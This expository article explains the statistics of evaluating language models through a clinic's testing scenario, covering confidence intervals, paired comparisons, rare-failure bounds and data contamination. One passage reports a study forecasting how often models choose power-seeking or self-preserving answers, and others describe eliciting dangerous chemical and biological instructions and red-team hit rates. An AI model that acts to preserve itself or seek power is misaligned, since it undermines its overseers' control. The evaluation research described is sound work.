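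Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on simulated tests where they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and find Clopper-Pearson too cautious. Clopper-Pearson may still be the right choice for the clinic, which would rather waste an afternoon than pass a model that should fail.

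They also found that the *bootstrap*, which estimates the error by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reaches the same conclusion from separate simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgement call, but a test that small is probably not enough to support any deployment decision.

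### Repeated attempts and related questions

So far we have assumed that each result is independent of the others. Running every task several times breaks that assumption, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. A second attempt at the same task therefore adds less information than a new task would.

Suppose a model makes m attempts at each of n tasks, and let r be the correlation between two attempts at the same task. r is 1 if repeated attempts always end the same way, and 0 if they are no more alike than attempts at different tasks. The number of successes on one task has variance mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)rp(1 − p), where the second term arises because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The variance of the overall score is then p(1 − p)/(nm) multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r.

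This multiplier is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give the same information. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 500 runs give as much information as about 147 independent cases. If the model scores 70 per cent, the margin is 7.4 points, compared with 4 for 500 independent cases.

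| Attempts at each of 100 tasks (r = 0.6) | Runs | Effective sample size | Margin at a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.0 points |
| 2 | 200 | 125 | 8.0 points |
| 5 | 500 | 147 | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 156 | 7.2 points |
| No limit | No limit | 167 | 7.0 points |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. Agents usually ran 64 times on each question.

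The same results can have very different standard errors, depending on which tasks the claim covers. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four runs per task. The agent solved 10 tasks every time and never solved 83, so its results varied on only 35. In one session, it succeeded in about 20 per cent of 512 runs. The standard error of that rate is 1.0 point for a repeat of the session on the same tasks. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, it is about 3 points, because the figures imply a correlation of about 0.66 between runs of the same task. The simple formula gives 1.75 points because it ignores which runs share a task.

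Questions about a shared text cause the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller calculated the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, allowing for correlation between answers about the same passage, and got 1.34 points instead of 0.44. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. The clinic would have this problem if it took ten questions from each of 50 patients.

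### More tasks or more attempts?

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, it is best to attempt as many tasks as possible, once each. In their example, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a 68 per cent smaller standard error than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. The example assumes a correlation of about 0.83 between attempts at the same task, higher than any they measured, but at 0.6 the reduction would still be 66 per cent.

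However, a new task usually costs more than another attempt at an old one. If writing a task costs c times as much as running it, the most economical number of attempts per task is roughly √(c(1 − r)/r). With r = 0.6, that is four attempts when c = 24 and one when c = 1. More attempts also make sense when no more tasks are available, or when the claim is about consistency.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much scores can vary between runs. The study tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with two harnesses and two settings for randomness. Each combination was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all, and its best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved only 15.5 per cent every time and 52.9 per cent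 at least once, though the higher figure matters only to users who can tell which attempt worked.

Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the *temperature* (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word), because doing so alters the model's behaviour and can make the differences between questions larger. Some variation also remains at temperature zero, because small rounding differences in the computation can change one word and then everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 1.8 points between runs at that setting.

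### Comparing two models

Suppose the clinic's present model answers 80 per cent of questions well and a new one answers 83 per cent well. The number of questions needed to detect this difference is usually calculated for a two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent *power*. Such a test finds a difference 5 per cent of the time if the models are equally good, and 80 per cent of the time if the true difference is 3 points.

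If each model answers a separate random sample, the variances add. The number of questions per model is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17)/0.03<sup>2</sup>, or about 2,600. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number needed, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their success rates. Suppose the models' results differ on 10 per cent of questions, with only the new model right on 6.5 per cent and only the old one right on 3.5 per cent. The new model's score minus the old one's on a single question is then 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.03<sup>2</sup>. Substituting this for the two variances above gives about 860 shared questions, a third as many.

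The clinic can use *McNemar's test*, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Out of 860 questions, the clinic would expect about 56 that only the new model gets right and about 30 that only the old one does. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would have a probability below 1 per cent. The separate 95 per cent intervals for the two scores would still overlap, so someone who compared the error bars by eye would probably miss the difference.

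The saving depends on how often the models disagree, which a small pilot can estimate. If they disagree on 20 per cent of questions, the clinic needs about 1,740 questions. If their results on the same question are no more alike than their results on different questions, it needs the full 2,600. Miller calculates that a slightly different case, also with a 3-point difference, needs 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

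Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than when measuring one model. Pairing cancels much of the variation in question difficulty, so more of the remaining error comes from randomness in individual answers, which averaging over attempts reduces. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that pairing can allow a test to detect differences several times smaller, especially when randomness in the answers outweighs the effect of which questions are in the test.

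Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine full runs per agent, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a 1-point improvement typically takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. The calculation leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so the result only establishes which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

### Many metrics and many models

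When two models are equally good, a test at the 5 per cent significance level still shows a difference one time in twenty. If the clinic compares two such models on 20 unrelated metrics, the probability that at least one metric shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false difference, since ten models make 45 pairs.

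The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. With 20 metrics, each must pass a test at 0.25 per cent. This keeps the chance of any spurious finding below 5 per cent but raises the number of shared questions needed in the example from about 860 to about 1,640. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It tests the smallest p-value against 5 per cent divided by 20, the next against 5 per cent divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

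Arawjo points out that Bonferroni is too strict when all the comparisons use the same questions, because their errors are strongly related. Naming one main metric before the test and treating results on the others as suggestions for further tests requires fewer test cases.

The clinic's decision needs no correction for multiple tests, because its model must meet both requirements, the one on dangerous answers and the one on needless referrals to a nurse. A model that falls short on either can be accepted only if it passes that test by luck. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the whole procedure therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting an inadequate model. Extra requirements do make a good model more likely to be rejected, since it has more tests to fail. The correction matters when *any* one of several good results would be enough.

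Published rankings contain many such comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalyses one public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correction. The test was too small to rank these pairs, though the models in them may still differ.

A team that tries 30 prompts and reports only the best one has made 30 comparisons, though its results show a single score. Part of that score will be luck, so the team should test the winning prompt again on fresh questions.

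### How often do evaluators report uncertainty?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced tests for language models. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 17 per cent chose any of their tasks at random, though the standard error assumes random selection.

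Practice may be improving. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audits papers on one narrow class of models, and 15 of the 27 that evaluated a model gave confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. But at least seven of the 27 had changed the design, the metric or the threshold after an evaluation, which can make an interval look better than it should. The set of papers is also too small and specialised to show much about the field. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a contribution to the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that evaluators still often treat models as if they always gave the same answer.

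### How many agent tasks does a decision need?

Agent tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often want to run only part of a test. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) uses completed public results to find out how large that part has to be. The full results show which agent in each pair did better. The paper replays these results in many different orders, usually 500 per comparison, and checks what someone who stopped early would have concluded.

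His main rule declares a result only if at most 5 per cent of bootstrap samples give the opposite result and the tasks seen so far include every group, such as every software project, in roughly its proper share. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved. Huang calls a fraction of the tasks sufficient if the rule declares a lead in at most 5 per cent of the cases where the full test shows none, denies a lead in at most 5 per cent of the cases where the full test shows one, and leaves at most 25 per cent of comparisons unresolved.

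The table gives the smallest fraction, in steps of 5 per cent, that is enough to answer each of three questions: whether one agent is ahead at all, ahead by more than 5 points, or ahead by more than 10 points.

| Test | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Over 5 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service with tools) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
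| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | about 300 | 276 | not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

The obstacle was usually unresolved comparisons rather than wrong conclusions. With a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, the rule met the limits on errors but left 94 per cent of comparisons unresolved. Much of the contrast with AppWorld seems to come from the requirement to cover every software project. On SWE-bench Lite, 75 per cent of the tasks were enough to detect any lead once each project was allowed to fall one task short of its share. Closer scores alone do not explain the contrast, since about 70 per cent of pairs were more than 10 points apart on both SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld.

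Changing the statistical test mattered less. With an exact version of McNemar's test, the fractions for any lead rose to 25 per cent on AppWorld, 35 per cent on tau-bench and 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost under 12 per cent of the total but never included enough tasks from every domain and led to some wrong conclusions.

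Huang says his results concern completed tests, not future tasks. The fractions look better because agreement with the full test is guaranteed once every task has run, even if the full test is too small to show which agent is better in general. They look worse when the question is whether one agent is ahead at all, because the rule then has to reproduce single-task leads, which few buyers would care about. The clinic therefore can't use the 15 or 90 per cent figures, but it can use the method by fixing the smallest lead that would make it switch models and the groups of patients it must cover, then replaying its own past results. Choosing tasks as the results come in could further reduce the number of tasks, but requires different statistical rules.

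## How can testing bound failures that are rare?

None of the 20 wrong answers in the clinic's test of 500 questions was dangerous. This is not enough to establish that the model meets the clinic's limit of 1 dangerous reply in 1,000, because a model with twice that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of giving no dangerous replies to 500 questions.

### The rule of three

A model that fails with probability p on each randomly drawn case gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The *upper bound* at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which a clean run has a probability of only 5 per cent:

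(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 500 clean answers the bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, six times the clinic's limit. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean answers. If two doctors each spend three minutes on every answer, checking them all takes 300 hours of work.

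To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases fail, a tester needs about 29,960 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the left side of the equation must also include the probability of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. The bound is then about 4.74/n, and the test needs about 47,400 cases.

A tester who accepts no failures will reject many good models. A model that fails once in 20,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 29,960 cases without a failure. Allowing a few failures in a larger test reduces the chance of rejecting a good model. The table shows this for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

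| Failures allowed | Cases needed | True failure rate at which a model passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,960 | 1 in 134,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 1 in 57,500 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 1 in 26,900 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans for 29,960 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400, a bad model gets two chances to pass. For a model exactly at the limit, this raises the chance of a false pass from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

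### The problem of scale

A model can pass a test without failing and still fail in use. A test of 10,000 cases will miss a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 about 90 per cent of the time, yet people who then use the model 10 million times can expect 100 such failures. This is consistent with the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000 after a test with no failures, or 3,000 failures in 10 million uses.

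To be 95 per cent confident that the expected number of failures in use is below one, a tester needs about three times as many test cases as there will be uses, and the model must pass them all. A clinic that gets 20,000 questions a year would need 60,000 test cases to cover that year. This is infeasible for a public chatbot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

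The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, and the rate depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) put the same 90 risky prompts to several models 100 times each. For 100,000 prompts of this kind, his results imply about 5,360 harmful answers from Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B and 1,260 from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a ratio of about four. The ratio rises to eleven if answers that should have been refusals also count as failures, and falls to two and a half if gibberish counts too.

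Every model in Broadwater's study had fewer failure-free prompts after 100 attempts than after three. Part of that drop is automatic, because more attempts give each prompt more chances to fail. The extra attempts reveal prompts that fail only occasionally, but they can't replace new prompts. If 1 in 1,000 user questions is of a certain kind, a random set of 90 has about a 91 per cent chance of containing none of that kind, and repeating the same set doesn't change that.

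### Limits that engineers found earlier

Engineers met the same problem with the computers that fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have a probability of failure of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one computer on test, or 114 years with 10,000, and would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

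Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, for example, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. However, Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. At the clinic, the model could answer 30,000 questions overnight, but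 the doctors would need months to mark the answers.

Multiplying the failure rates of several imperfect systems gives the rate at which they all fail together only if they fail independently, which is hard to confirm by testing. Suppose engineers write several versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours. But shared mistakes might make them fail together once in 10 million hours, and a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by that of the filter behind it is also assuming that the two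 fail independently.

Repairing each failure and continuing to test isn't enough either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system that engineers repaired after every failure. Raising the average time between failures to 289 time units took a testing period 22 times that long, and raising it to 1,054 took one about 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can provide much reassurance that it hasn't.

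Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a test without failures. If a system has worked for a time t<sub>0</sub> without failing, the probability that it will work for a further time t is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, so someone who wants an even chance of 10<sup>9</sup> hours without failure must first observe 10<sup>9</sup> hours without failure. To claim much more than the test has shown, an evaluator must start with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

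### Starting from a belief one can defend

A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The result is the lowest confidence that any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs would give after the test.

Suppose the clinic has good reason to think there is a 90 per cent chance that its model gives a dangerous reply at most once in 10,000 answers. In the worst case consistent with this, the 90 per cent lies at exactly 1 in 10,000. The other 10 per cent lies just above the clinic's limit of 1 in 1,000, where a bad model is hardest to detect. After n clean answers, the confidence that the model meets the limit is

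0.9 × 0.9999<sup>n</sup> / (0.9 × 0.9999<sup>n</sup> + 0.1 × 0.999<sup>n</sup>)

This reaches 95 per cent after about 830 clean answers. If the clinic can justify only a 50 per cent chance at the start, it needs about 3,270, and with 10 per cent it needs about 5,710. Unlike the rule of three, the calculation gives a degree of belief about this particular model, but the reduction in testing comes entirely from evidence the clinic must have before testing starts.

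A good track record provides less of this evidence than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all ten earlier products of a method met their requirements, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and they point out that there is no measure of similarity for software. The same difficulty arises when a developer retrains a language model or gives it new tools.

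Weak prior evidence can even make further testing counterproductive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that test results are independent, and shows that a growing number of successes can *reduce* their confidence. Suppose the clinic gives a 90 per cent chance to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 9 per cent to one just above 1 in 1,000. The remaining 1 per cent covers the possibility that the model is bad but the test can't reveal it, perhaps because the questions are too alike. After 5,000 clean answers, the clinic is about 98 per cent confident that the model has the lower failure rate. That confidence falls to 82 per cent after 30,000 clean answers and 38 per cent after 50,000. Even a good model should have failed a few times by then, so a longer clean record makes a broken test more likely.

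The clinic would avoid this result if it could justify giving some weight to failure rates far below 1 in 10,000, since these would also explain a long clean run. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the model might be much better than the limit, and that the test would reveal its failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) is more encouraging. Under the prior beliefs it considers, an assessor who allows for dependence between tests ends up nearly as confident after a clean test as one who assumes independence.

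### Importance sampling

Other methods try to get more information out of each test case. *Importance sampling* draws cases from a source that produces failures more often, then corrects for having done so:

1. Choose a substitute model that fails more often than the real one.
2. Collect answers from the substitute and pick out the failures.
3. Give each failure a weight, which is the probability that the real model would produce that answer divided by the probability that the substitute would.
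4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers.

Suppose the substitute gives 1,000 answers, ten of them are failures, and each of those ten is 10,000 times less likely to come from the real model than from the substitute. The estimated failure rate of the real model is then 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in a million. Sampling the real model directly would take about a million answers to produce one such failure.

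Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the substitute by *activation steering*, which shifts the numbers inside the model in a chosen direction while it runs. Steering requires no retraining, and they can adjust its strength. If the steered model differs too much from the real one, a few answers with large weights dominate the result and make it unstable. One remedy is to have the steered model write only the first part of the answer and the real model write the rest. The researchers try several substitutes on a subset of the prompts, then use the best one on all the prompts.

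The method assumes that the steered model will produce every important kind of failure that the real model can. If the real model sometimes confuses two drugs and the steered model never does, the estimate leaves out that danger, and nobody could tell from the results. The estimated failure probability also applies only to a fixed prompt, so the clinic would still need a representative set of prompts.

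Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces rare outputs without using a second model. They studied how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that scores as very hard to read on a standard readability index. Their procedure cuts a story at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects that ending by a rule that favours high scores on the index. After many rounds, hard texts are common in the sample. The researchers know how the rule distorts the probability of each text, up to a constant that they can estimate, so they can correct for it. They repeat this with rules of different strengths, some favouring high scores and others low scores, and combine the results.

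With about 400 million tokens for each method, direct sampling produced few or no stories at the extremes. The new procedure could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with narrower relative error margins at the extremes. But when the researchers doubled the run length, some of the lowest estimates changed by nearly 100%, so they think these estimates are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

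This assumes that the procedure has run long enough to visit everywhere failures occur. The procedure also needs a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to failure. A verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" gives it no direction to follow, so the researchers recommend a smoother measure that tracks the property of interest. Such a measure can also be misleading. The hardest texts in the experiment were often highly repetitive. One repeats "ru" more than 50 times, which raises its score because the index counts the letters in a word.

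### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

*Splitting* replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely steps. For increasing levels L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and so on, up to the failure itself, the probability of failure is

P(reach L<sub>1</sub>) × P(reach L<sub>2</sub>, given L<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(fail, given the last level)

The tester draws 1,000 cases, scores how close each one comes to failing, and sets the first level so that a tenth of the cases reach it. The tester keeps only those that reach it, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a case back below the level. The tester repeats these steps, raising the level each time, until the cases are actual failures. With six levels, each reached by one case in ten, 6,000 cases and their variations are enough to estimate a probability of one in a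 million.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested this on models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular target token as the most likely next one. The score was the target token's lead or deficit against the strongest other token. Changing a word in the input can make this score jump unpredictably, so they varied the numbers in the model's final layer instead. They chose target tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

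Two importance sampling methods that searched possible inputs often found no failures among the rarest cases and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that recombines parts of the observed internal numbers avoided zeros but usually gave estimates that were too high. The splitting estimates were closest to the truth on average, though they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better than splitting because it tended to overestimate.

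The researchers had to fit a formula to the internal numbers they had observed so that they could vary those numbers realistically. The estimate relies on this formula where they had no observations, and they traced some severe underestimates to the formula's errors there. The procedure may also reach combinations of numbers that no real text produces. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds, and they have not tested large models or ordinary prompts.

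### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be risky even if the model answers it safely in the test, so Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is to give one particular answer, they can calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the answer to appear.

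They then look at how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. They give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln q), where q is its elicitation probability. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of largest and smallest values, the logarithm of the proportion of prompts above a given score often follows a straight line when plotted against high scores. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

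On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln q for the riskiest prompt by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

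For the main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

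Some forecasts missed by a wide margin, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These errors were mostly in tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. They matter less to a developer who wants to know whether any prompt will work reliably than to one who needs the exact risk.

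The researchers also tried a more realistic measure, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checking for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They forecast when some prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers, and were right 75 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to a model and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not.

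The forecast assumes that the worst prompt in use will be a more extreme version of the worst prompts in the test. If the clinic's model gives dangerous advice only when a patient mentions one rare drug, and no test question mentions it, the ten riskiest questions won't reveal the problem. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to rank as the riskiest. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model. They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of prompts tested, because checking at the scale of real use would have been too expensive.

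### Why a red team's hits are not a failure rate

Suppose the clinic's two doctors spend their week of red teaming on 2,000 questions and get 40 dangerous replies. That 2 per cent failure rate applies to their questions, which they chose because they expected trouble. They probably also reused any wording that got a dangerous reply, so many of the 40 may be the same failure.

The failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often each kind of question occurs, which the red team's count doesn't measure. A phrasing that produces a dangerous reply half the time adds 1 in 2 million to the failure rate if one patient question in a million uses it, but 1 in 200 if one question in 100 does. The second figure is five times the clinic's whole limit.

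A search for failures that finds none doesn't give a failure rate either. The rule of three applies only to randomly sampled cases, and 2,000 unsuccessful attacks are not a random sample of patients' questions. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice and can also miss common behaviour by looking in the wrong place.

Importance sampling also concentrates on cases where failures are common, but it corrects the result using the probability of each case under both distributions. Nobody knows the probability that a doctor on a red team would think of a particular question, so the clinic can't make this correction. It can instead search last year's questions for the phrasings that caused trouble and estimate how often patients use them. Multiplying each phrasing's frequency by its failure rate and adding the results, without counting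 any question twice, estimates how much the known problems contribute to the overall failure rate. The true rate could be much higher, because this total leaves out problems the doctors didn't find.

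## Which errors remain however many tests are run?

Suppose the clinic's model answers 80 per cent of patients' questions well, but the doctors mark the test against reference answers, some of which follow an outdated guideline. They therefore reject some good answers, and the model scores 75 per cent on average. Marking ten times as many questions would bring the score closer to 75 per cent, not to 80. The 5-point difference is a *validity error*, a gap between what a test measures and what the claim is about. A careless marker would have a similar effect.

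### Bias and variance

Let p be the true rate, b the validity error or *bias*, and e the chance error that comes from the particular sample of questions. The score is p + b + e, so it misses the true rate by b + e, and the square of that is b<sup>2</sup> + 2be + e<sup>2</sup>. Over many samples e averages zero, which removes the middle term, and the average of e<sup>2</sup> is the variance. The average squared error of the score is therefore

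mean squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

The bias is 5 percentage points, so its square is 25. With 400 questions, the variance is 75 × 25/400, or about 4.7, and the typical total error is the square root of the sum, 5.4 points. With 4,000 questions, the variance falls to 0.47 and the total error to 5.0 points. The extra 3,600 answers take doctors 360 hours, at six minutes each, and reduce the error by 0.4 points. If the doctors instead spend 40 hours correcting the original 400 reference answers and this halves the bias, the error falls from 5.4 to 3.3 points.

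The larger test can also be more misleading. The 95 per cent confidence interval would include the true 80 per cent about a third of the time with 400 questions, but almost never with 4,000, because the interval would be narrower and still centred on the wrong figure.

As a rule, once the standard error is smaller than the bias one has reason to suspect, the next hour is better spent checking the test than adding questions. The standard error falls below a 5-point bias at 75 questions and below a 1-point bias at about 1,700. Comparisons between models are a partial exception, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out of the difference.

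Evaluators can't subtract the bias because they don't know its size in advance. They can get a rough idea of it with little work by rechecking 50 items chosen at random. If six are faulty, such faults could shift the score by around 12 points. If none are, about 6 per cent of all the items could still be faulty, by the rule of three. That much uncertainty is acceptable for a buyer who needs a model to get half the answers right, but not for one who wants to detect a 3-point difference.

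### Tasks that do not represent the real work

A small mismatch between test questions and real ones can matter a great deal when the claim is about rare failures. Suppose 1 per cent of the clinic's real questions come from dialysis patients, the test contains no such questions, and the model gives dangerous answers to a fifth of them. Those questions alone produce 2 dangerous replies in every 1,000, twice the clinic's limit, and a test with 30,000 safe answers would not reveal the problem.

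Public tests seldom match a particular buyer's work. The original SWE-bench, for example, took all its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A bank that maintains 30-year-old programs in another language learns little from the results about how often a model would fail on its own code. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure evaluation results are informative outside the test settings.

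The clinic can compare the test with real use by grading the model's answers to a random sample of recent patient questions. It can then sort the questions by topic and see whether any topic is missing from the test or has a different failure rate in the sample than in the test. This comparison will miss topics too rare to appear in the sample and topics that don't exist yet, such as a drug that reaches the market next year.

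### Leaked answers

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed subset of SWE-bench, come from public code repositories that also contain their fixes. Developers often train models on the same repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for evidence that models had seen this material in training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its solution, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much each reply revealed.

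All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, hidden tests require a parameter that the problem statement doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software.

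This is conclusive evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, though OpenAI also found signs that a model is more likely to solve a problem it has seen. A search like this can also miss material that a model remembers well enough to help it solve a task but not well enough to recite.

The usual check for leaked test questions is to write new ones and see whether the score drops. If a model gets 80 per cent of 400 published questions right and 70 per cent of 400 new ones, the difference is more than three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions may be harder. The tester can check this by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before the first set came out. If its score also drops by about ten points, the new questions are harder, but if it stays level, a leak is the likelier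 cause.

A fresh test question may still resemble one the model saw in training, such as an old exam question with different numbers. Questions also stay fresh only as long as nobody who trains models can see them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps private except for twelve samples. But OpenAI, which funded the collection, has exclusive access to part of it.

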